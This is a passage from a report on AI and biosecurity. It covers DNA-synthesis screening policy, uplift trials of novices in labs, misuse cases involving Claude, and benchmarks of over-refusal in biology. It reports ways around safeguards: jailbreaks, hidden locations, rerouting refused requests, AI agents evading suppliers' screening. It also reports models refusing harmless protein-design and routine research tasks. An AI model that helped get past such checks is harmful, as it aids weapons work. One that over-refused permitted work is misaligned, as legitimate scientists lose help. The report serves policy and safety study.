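The largest gap in the American policy is that it doesn't cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but NTI points out that one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Criminals don't usually have federal funding, so the policy mostly affects them indirectly, by changing how suppliers screen all their customers.

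Several biologists quoted in *Science* welcomed the policy but listed other weaknesses, according to a Chinese account of the reporting, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. A later administration could also revise the policy without Congress.

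Two bills before Congress would go further. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped organise the letter and announced it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

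No country can close the gap alone. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes that no binding global standard requires suppliers to apply the same checks, so how closely an order is checked can depend more on where the customer places it than on how risky it is. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* explains that countries don't have to adopt it. Mehta and Hopkins are more hopeful about economic pressure. The United States accounts for about 30% to 40% of purchases, and foreign suppliers that want American customers must meet American rules. They think requirements covering the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide. China has no national screening policy, but some of its biggest suppliers have joined an industry group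 whose members agree to screen orders.

A model's refusal makes it harder to learn what to do, and perhaps harder to get coaching on how to do it, while a supplier's check makes it harder to obtain physical materials. A jailbreak gets past the refusal but doesn't affect the supplier's check. That check also works against people who never used AI, and against people using an open model whose safeguards they have removed.

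The supplier can also ask for proof of identity and see exactly what the customer wants, whereas a model usually has only the text of a conversation. But screening doesn't stop an attacker who gets the materials another way or whose plan doesn't involve synthetic DNA.

The steps aren't completely independent, because some knowledge helps people get around controls on materials. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of questions for testing models' hazardous knowledge, makes this point as part of its response to the objection that materials are the bottleneck. It adds that automation and outsourcing may weaken those controls, and that knowledge of more dangerous threats could increase the damage even if success is no easier.

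Controls on materials can also make the skill problem worse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls force covert programmes to combine equipment and supplies that come from different sources and may not work together. The programmes then have to do more experiments, which expose gaps in their expertise. This is one reason she prefers policies that disrupt learning and coordination over new rules for each new technology.

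### The same sum, quoted by both sides

An invented example shows how people can agree on the numbers and still disagree about refusals. Suppose an attack needs knowledge, skill and materials, and a would-be attacker has a 0.2 chance of getting the knowledge, a 0.05 chance of having enough skill and a 0.1 chance of obtaining the materials. If these are independent, the chance of success is

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001,

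or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose AI raises the chance of getting the knowledge to 0.8 and changes nothing else. The chance of success becomes 4 in 1,000.

The risk has quadrupled, as someone worried about AI can say, but a critic can also correctly say that 996 out of 1,000 attackers still fail, almost all of them for lack of skill or materials. Whether three extra successes in 1,000 attempts are tolerable depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does, both of which are included in the formula for added harm.

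In this calculation, even if AI made the knowledge certain, the chance would rise only to 5 in 1,000. Skill has much more room to improve, and the table shows what happens if AI coaching raises it from 0.05 to 0.2.

| Invented case | Knowledge | Skill | Materials | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
| AI supplies knowledge | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 4 |
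| AI also improves skill | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 16 |
| AI does both, but suppliers check more strictly | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 4 |

With the added coaching, the risk is 16 times what it was without AI, although four-fifths of attackers still lack the skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's disagreement with Brent and McKelvey therefore matters a lot for refusals. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the second row roughly describes the current situation; if Brent and McKelvey are right, the third row does. In the last row, stricter suppliers cancel out the effect of the coaching, whether or not the model refused anything.

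This result depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge, skill and materials are independent. A trained scientist with a laboratory is likely to have all three, and most other people have none. Suppose the 5% with enough skill also have the knowledge and the materials. The chance of success without AI is then 5%, 50 times higher than before, and giving knowledge to everyone else doesn't change it. An average over all possible attackers can therefore hide both the people who are already dangerous and the people AI would help most, who lack only one of the three.

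### Attacks that need only a computer

Materials are hardly a barrier in hacking. A cyberattack needs a computer and an internet connection, so the chance of getting the materials is close to 1. If the other numbers in the invented example stay the same, the chance of success starts at 10 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and it rises to 160 in 1,000 if AI improves both knowledge and skill.

AI can also replace human skill more directly in hacking than in laboratory work. A model can write and run code itself, but a person who gets answers from a model about laboratory work still has to do that work by hand.

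The best evidence on how attackers use this help comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), in which Guru, Moix and Klein studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. They added these parts instead of multiplying them so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still get a substantial score.

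Technical skill was one component of the score. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Skill therefore accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The number of different techniques an attacker used was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27.

The tasks attackers gave the model were more informative. Most used it to prepare for attacks, and 560 of the 832 accounts had it help write malware. Only 54 used it to move through a victim's network after breaking in, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The highest score, 100, went to a group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts, but it had built a system in which Claude carried out many stages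 of the attack by itself. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration, meaning how well attackers get AI to link the stages together, has replaced technical skill as the dividing line between low-risk and high-risk attackers.

The data don't fully support "no longer," because the study has no comparable group of attackers from before AI. The sample also leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't catch, and the most skilled attackers may be the best at hiding. The score measures how concerning an account's activity was, not whether its attacks succeeded. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but better detection may explain part of that increase.

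Even so, a correlation of 0.28 is hard to reconcile with the idea that only skilled hackers can do much with a model's help. Orchestration is also a skill, and it resembles the work of joining up different stages that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers so difficult in weapons programmes. But a hacker can build that skill into software and give someone else a copy. The designers of the Soviet anthrax weapon could not pass on their experience this way.

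A refusal in this domain withholds work as well as information, so the argument about tacit knowledge gives developers little reason to relax it. If the refusal fails, no supplier checks an order afterwards, though the attacker still has to get past the target's own defences.

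## What trials and known cases show about AI help

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees with Brent and McKelvey about how much a chatbot could help a beginner in a laboratory. Since 2025, researchers have tested this directly by giving beginners laboratory tasks, letting some of them use AI, and counting how many succeed.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares people who have AI with similar people who don't. If the home cooks copying the house sauce could choose whether to use the chatbot, the keener ones might choose it more often, which would make the comparison misleading. Assigning the cooks at random should make the two groups much alike apart from the chatbot. Many researchers report uplift as the ratio of the two groups' success rates, but that ratio means little without the rates themselves.

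Trials of AI help normally give the comparison group internet access. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) mentions an earlier classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists dual-use information. The exercise had no comparison group, so it didn't measure what the students would have found with a search engine.

A real attacker may have better help than the internet, such as a friend with training or an open model without safeguards. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that compared Beam with another company's model, Kimi K3. This comparison measures what releasing Beam would add, so the difference could be zero even if both models helped a great deal.

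In these trials, researchers often switch off some safeguards to learn what a model can do for someone who has got past them. Such a trial roughly measures the value of a jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact. It doesn't account for the work of finding the jailbreak, any accuracy the model loses because of it, or the chance that the developer bans the account.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that needs some of the same skills. The volunteers usually get a laboratory and materials and work in the open, whereas an attacker would have to obtain supplies, work in secret and turn the product into something that causes harm. But a determined attacker could spend far longer on the work than a volunteer would.

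### Active Site's trial

The largest trial of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Of the 153, 77 could use both AI and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

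The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with no safety classifiers running. All participants took a four-hour course in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and they worked alone. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

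The trial had five tasks. Three of them, which the researchers called the core, represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
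| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main outcome measure, which the researchers chose in advance. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

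The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference for growing cells came closest to significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of those without. That difference was significant, but it was one of many comparisons.

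AI seems to have helped people make progress more than it helped them finish. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an exploratory analysis, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

### What so few completions can rule out

The two groups had only nine completions between them, so two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the real rates were much lower, the trial would probably have missed a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

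The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues decided after the fact to pool all five tasks in a statistical model. The model's estimate for the core tasks was a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% probability that the true ratio lay between 0.69 and 2.35.

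If 1,000 beginners each had the use of a laboratory for eight weeks, about 66 would complete the core tasks at the trial's internet-only rate. With AI, the best estimate is 87, but the number could be anywhere from 45 to 155.

A very large effect is therefore unlikely for the average beginner using the models of mid-2025. The earlier invented example, in which AI coaching quadrupled an attacker's chance of having enough skill, seems to overstate the effect of those models. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, assumed in his model of bioterrorism that AI would enable an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus. That would be about 166 successes per 1,000 in this example, slightly above the top of the range. However, his assumption concerned a level of AI ability, not particular models. The trial can't rule out a doubling, which would matter a lot if a single success could cause a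 catastrophe.

Five of the 76 people in the internet-only group completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher or AI. More than half grew human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people can learn basic laboratory skills in days or weeks and that only expert judgement takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The results for growing cells fit this view, but most participants still couldn't assemble the DNA or produce the virus after eight weeks.

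Success was also concentrated in a few people. If the three core tasks had been independent, only about 1% of the internet-only group would have completed them all (0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12), but the actual figure was more than five times higher. This is partly because people had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, but some beginners were also evidently much more capable than others. Threat models should focus on these more capable beginners, and an average over all beginners is a poor measure of their ability.

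The trial made the work easier. Active Site supplied the materials and simplified the DNA task, and participants did not have to carry the product of one task into the next. But participants couldn't study in the evenings or ask another person for help, though an attacker might.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller trial had results more favorable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The task was to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five people had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

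Three of the five people with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three of five without AI, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to two. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the trial doesn't show what either group could have done alone.

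The observations are more useful than the totals. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and sound. It repeatedly told them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The text-only o1 model seemed to fix this, but its long answers slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people and conditions vary too much. They would rather record in detail where people fail and how they use AI. Those details can show how AI helps, but a study of ten people can't show whether it raised the success rate enough to justify changing policy. Active Site's trial both compared success rates and recorded in detail where people stopped.

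### Trials on paper and on computers

AI makes a much bigger difference on tasks that need no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 beginners worked on difficult biology problems on a computer. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, with or without AI.

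The beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the beginners still got most of the problems wrong. The ratio of those figures is 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from weighting the tasks differently. Experts had also answered four of the sets of questions, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, and the beginners with AI beat them on three.

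Unlike Active Site's trial, this study left safeguards on, but 89.6% of participants still reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work. Most of them apparently didn't need a sophisticated jailbreak, although this finding relies on self-reports.

Anthropic's 2025 planning trial of Claude Opus 4 also found a large effect. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of 2.53. Every participant still made critical errors. Zhang and colleagues say the trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to the model. They also note that earlier uplift trials were very small, some with only eight to ten participants.

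| Trial | What it measured | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Completion of three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Success in the laboratory on the first attempt | 1 of 5 people | 3 of 5 people |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on computer-based problems | About 5% | About 17% |
| Anthropic | Average score of a written plan | 25% | 63% |

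### Why the effect is smaller at the bench

A model can complete a written test by itself, but in a laboratory somebody still has to handle the cells. Zhang and colleagues found that on written tests, models working alone often scored higher than beginners using them, so some beginners would have done better by copying the model's answer.

The grading also differs, because a written plan earns marks for each part that is right, while an experiment can fail because of one mistake. Anthropic's participants could therefore score much higher with AI even if none of them produced a plan that would work.

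Beginners also had trouble getting useful help from the models. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, but this is weak evidence that AI didn't help, because people who are struggling may ask more questions.

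A later analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio suggests that much of the problem in the trial was wrong advice, although some people took the trial as proof that tacit knowledge is the real barrier. The analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), re-examines the DNA task. That task began with a step that needed no manual skill, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and the right way to join them.

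In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials were counted as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, which is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% for the original 56. The 29 may have been better than the others at laboratory work, so 41% could be too high for beginners in general.

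Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that the older models handled badly written questions much worse. If better advice had led all 60 people to the right approach and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12, even with no improvement in anyone's manual skill.

Machines may also take over some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three kinds of task that combine biology and software: writing instructions for a laboratory robot, designing DNA for assembly, and getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In three laboratory experiments, a robot following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA correctly.

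The robot result weakens the distinction between bench tasks and computer tasks, at least for people who have such a robot. The screening result also affects the materials barrier, because suppliers' checks protect less if AI can help people evade them. But Liu and colleagues tested agents on defined tasks, and a real order would also have to pass the supplier's checks on the customer.

### What forecasters expected

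Most experts thought AI would help more than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of Active Site's trial before they came out. The table shows the median predictions for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks.

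| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists did worst, perhaps because specialists forget how hard their work is for a beginner. However, the groups were so small that chance could explain the differences.

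The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%.

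A fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk of an outbreak. The increase may be smaller partly because the outbreak question included laboratory accidents, which can happen without AI helping beginners. An attacker also has to do much more than complete three laboratory tasks.

The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those predictions look low now that Rodriguez and colleagues have traced many of the failures to mistakes that newer models don't make.

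### Trials of newer models

The main objection to Active Site's trial is that the models it tested are now well over a year old. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published lessons from one of the people who ran the trial. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. A developer usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so it can't wait for an eight-week trial.

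The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using the results to check whether quicker tests are reliable. This would work for models that developers host themselves, because they can tighten the safeguards if a trial reveals a problem, but not for open models, which they can't recall.

Finding people to run Active Site's trial was harder than funding it. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the costs of two well-known sets of biology questions (about $0.4 million and $2.9 million), but it took the full attention of a four-person team for more than a year. Safeguards also take months to build, so METR's author thinks developers should have them ready before a trial shows that they are needed.

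The same post warns that trials may underestimate what AI can do in practice. People may learn to use a model better over time, and other companies may build tools that make it more useful. Both could raise the success rate without any change to the model.

Newer trials have not yet filled the gap. In its November 2026 trial of Beam, Reflection scored written plans for reconstructing a virus against specialists' criteria. The trial involved no laboratory work, so it couldn't show whether the plans would succeed. Reflection had begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but they were at an early stage.

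### Beginners and experts

Another objection is that beginners are the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists in the relevant field would mostly gain speed, a wider range of ideas and help with troubleshooting.

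AI help to experts could matter as much as help to beginners, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 beginners attempt something difficult and AI raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. That adds ten successes. If 100 experts try and AI raises their chance from 20% to 30%, that also adds ten. Someone comparing only the ratios would think the help to beginners was the bigger problem, because their chance doubled while the experts' rose by half.

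The evidence on experts comes from written work. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, involving 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, found no statistically significant effect, although the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Later models have helped experts more. In an Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well at planning how to reconstruct a virus with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of 33 experts, the average score was 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

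No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists at the bench. A METR author expects such trials to be much harder than Active Site's. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and original research has no agreed measure of success. Research with both medical and harmful uses would also need closer supervision. These trials matter most for Anthropic's threat model for novel weapons, which involves groups with expert help.

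### Scientists who used Claude

Some evidence about experts comes from real cases of AI use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological work that could support a weapons programme. They worked in or through places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and hid their location to get access.

| User | Kind of work | What happened |
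|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists | A grant application for altering a virus carried by mosquitoes | A classifier blocked the request. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. |
| A researcher outside the US | Planning and data analysis for research on bird flu in mammals | Classifiers confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models before it banned the account. |
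| A customer of a reseller | A grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus | Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour. Anthropic later banned the account. |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of venom molecules, mainly for designing medicines | The classifier mostly allowed the work. Anthropic later banned the account. |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigning toxins on a computer | The classifier mostly allowed the work. Anthropic later banned the accounts. |

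Anthropic does not claim that any of these people intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. The same work could lead to a vaccine or a painkiller. Reasons for suspicion included the first project's link to a military research institute and the researcher's request, in the last case, that Claude keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Neither fact proves what the research was for, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement without the details it withheld.

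The cases vary in how much the model contributed. Anthropic thinks the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help from the weaker models, while Opus 5 supplied the central idea and the experimental design for the third user's grant application. A good application is still far from a successful experiment, but a scientist with a suitable laboratory could go on to do the work.

Refusals kept the bird flu researcher away from Anthropic's best models, which probably reduced the help that person received. But in the first case, the platform's developer sent refused requests to other models with weaker safeguards. The classifiers mostly let the work on venoms and toxins through because Anthropic had designed them to stop beginners from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify a scientist's intent, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological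 help only to vetted users.

The five cases show that trained scientists find the models useful enough to go to some trouble to get access to them. They don't show how common dangerous research is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

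Anthropic found a similar pattern in conventional weapons, where users already had much of the expertise, equipment and materials they needed. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while developing guided rockets. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts.

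### What this means for skills and materials

The trials partly support the critics' third premise. In Active Site's trial, about 95% of beginners failed to complete the core tasks, even with a laboratory, materials and AI without safety classifiers. Jailbreaking a mid-2025 model probably would not have made the average beginner a capable virologist within eight weeks.

The premise is less certain to hold for current models, because some of those failures came from wrong advice, which better models can correct. Manual work still requires practice or a machine. The size of this effect is uncertain until someone repeats the laboratory trial with current models.

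We can learn much less about materials from the trials, because the researchers supplied them. Someone without access to a laboratory would have done worse than Active Site's participants, and AI might or might not have helped with that problem. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that AI could help with at least one part of that problem, suppliers' screening of DNA orders.

The premise hardly applies to trained scientists with their own laboratories, who already have many of the skills and materials that beginners lack. A refusal may therefore withhold something they can use. The written trials and Anthropic's cases suggest that AI can save these scientists time and improve their plans, but nobody has measured how much more they achieve in the laboratory with AI. The difficulty of laboratory work is therefore a better argument for answering a beginner's basic questions than for giving expert-level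 help to anyone who asks.

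## What refusals cost legitimate users

The critics' last premise is that refusals do legitimate users a great deal of harm. Much of that harm comes from over-refusal, as when a safety classifier blocks a patient's harmless question about a blood test. Several research groups have measured how often models refuse harmless requests in biology. A refusal rate shows who gets refused, but not how much work the refusals prevented.

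### Moving the threshold and improving the judgement

Across 32 models tested on OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts, those with more safety training tended to over-refuse more, as Weidener, Brkić and colleagues report in *RefusalBench* (2026). This is some evidence for the common view that a model that refuses more dangerous requests will also refuse more harmless ones. But a correlation between models doesn't show that a developer has to accept more over-refusal to make a model safer.

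A filter might score each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks and block everything above 50. If the developer lowers the threshold to 30, the filter blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. As long as the scores stay the same, every gain in safety makes the filter less useful. But the developer can also improve the scores, so that harmful requests score higher and harmless ones lower. The same threshold then stops more attackers and fewer legitimate users. For example, a restaurant could protect its secret sauce recipe by having its chatbot refuse every question that mentions the sauce, or it could teach the chatbot to distinguish requests for the recipe from questions about whether the sauce contains nuts.

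The difference matters a lot when harmful requests are rare. Suppose people send a million biology queries, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

Harmful queries caught: 0.99 × 100 = 99

False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

If each query comes from a different person, the filter wrongly blocks about 10,000 people. It misclassifies only a small share of the harmful queries and of the harmless ones, but because harmless queries far outnumber harmful ones, only about 1% of its flags are right.

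Suppose the developer cuts the filter's false alarms by 85% without missing any more harmful queries. About 1,500 people are still wrongly blocked, and about 6% of flags are right. For half of the flags to be right, the filter would have to flag only one harmless query in 10,000. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a single flag as evidence that someone is dangerous, though a flag may still justify withholding an answer.

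### Matched requests

Early tests of over-refusal used harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Models now do so well on the best known of these, *XSTest*, that Stanford AIMS Lab's page for it marks it as saturated. Weidener and colleagues built a harder test for working biologists. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts, and each set repeats one protein-design task with three different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. They ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models.

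The last column below is Youden's J, the share of the riskiest prompts that a model refused minus the share of the harmless prompts that it refused. A model that refuses all of the riskiest prompts and none of the harmless ones scores 1, and a model that refuses both at the same rate scores 0.

| Model | Harmless target, refused | Riskiest target, refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
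| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.01 |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless tasks as Opus 4.5. It didn't refuse any more of the riskiest prompts, because Opus 4.5 already refused all of them. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 23 prompts went from mostly answered to mostly refused, 21 of them with harmless targets, and none went the other way. Opus 4.7 seems to have a lower threshold for refusing, without better judgement.

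Grok 4.20's results are the best evidence that a model can refuse most risky requests without refusing many harmless ones. But J counts every refusal of the riskiest prompts as correct, even though Weidener and colleagues wrote those prompts as legitimate research. A scientist who wants a protein that binds to a toxin may be working on an antidote. Grok 4.20, GPT-5.5 and all four Claude models refused every time on 15 separate prompts that asked for plainly harmful help, so those prompts don't show a difference between them.

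Good judgement about plain requests doesn't make a model hard to jailbreak. An attacker could jailbreak Grok 4.5, a later model, for an estimated $58.

### Suspicious words and hidden hazards

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on longer jobs. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task asks for molecules that bind to a snake toxin, of the kind antivenom researchers look for. One hazardous task asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only someone who analyses the attached file would discover that the protein is toxic.

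Across 16 tested combinations of a model and the software that turns it into an agent, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The two rates were strongly correlated (0.91), which suggests that the systems differed mainly in how strict they were and hardly at all in how well they told the two kinds of task apart.

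Most refusals came from the developers' filters, which blocked requests before the model examined them. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. When the researchers asked models to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of hazardous tasks, up from 13%. This is only weak evidence that reasoning helps, because the filters had blocked so many requests that few were left to judge.

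The test was designed with words like "pathogen" throughout its routine tasks and hazards hidden in data files, so a filter that reacts to wording was bound to do badly. The paper also acknowledges that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe and that a developer could reasonably refuse some of them. The results are strong evidence that current filters react to vocabulary, but weak evidence of how the same filters handle someone who openly asks for something dangerous.

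### Three tiers of risk

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers the open requests. The researchers sorted 542 expert-written prompts into three tiers. The top tier has 249 prompts on the narrow set of subjects most relevant to a catastrophe, which they think a model should refuse to discuss with any ordinary user or scientist. The middle tier has 149 prompts on dual-use research, which in their view a model should discuss only with verified researchers. The other 144 prompts are harmless, though many are about topics close to a dangerous subject, and they think a model should answer these for everyone.

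Across 52 models, refusal rates for prompts in the top two tiers ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Over-refusal varied much less. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, while Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Most of the harmless prompts these two models refused were near the boundary. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the trade-off "real but bounded".

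GPT-5.5 answered nearly all of BioTIER's harmless prompts but refused more than half of the harmless protein-design tasks in RefusalBench. The first set includes a lot of general and educational questions, while the second consists of professional work. Someone studying for an exam and someone designing an enzyme can therefore have very different experiences of the same model. (The two tests also disagree about Kimi K2.6, which was the strictest model in RefusalBench and one of the more permissive in BioTIER. A gap that large probably has more to do with how the researchers reached the model or classed its replies than with biology.)

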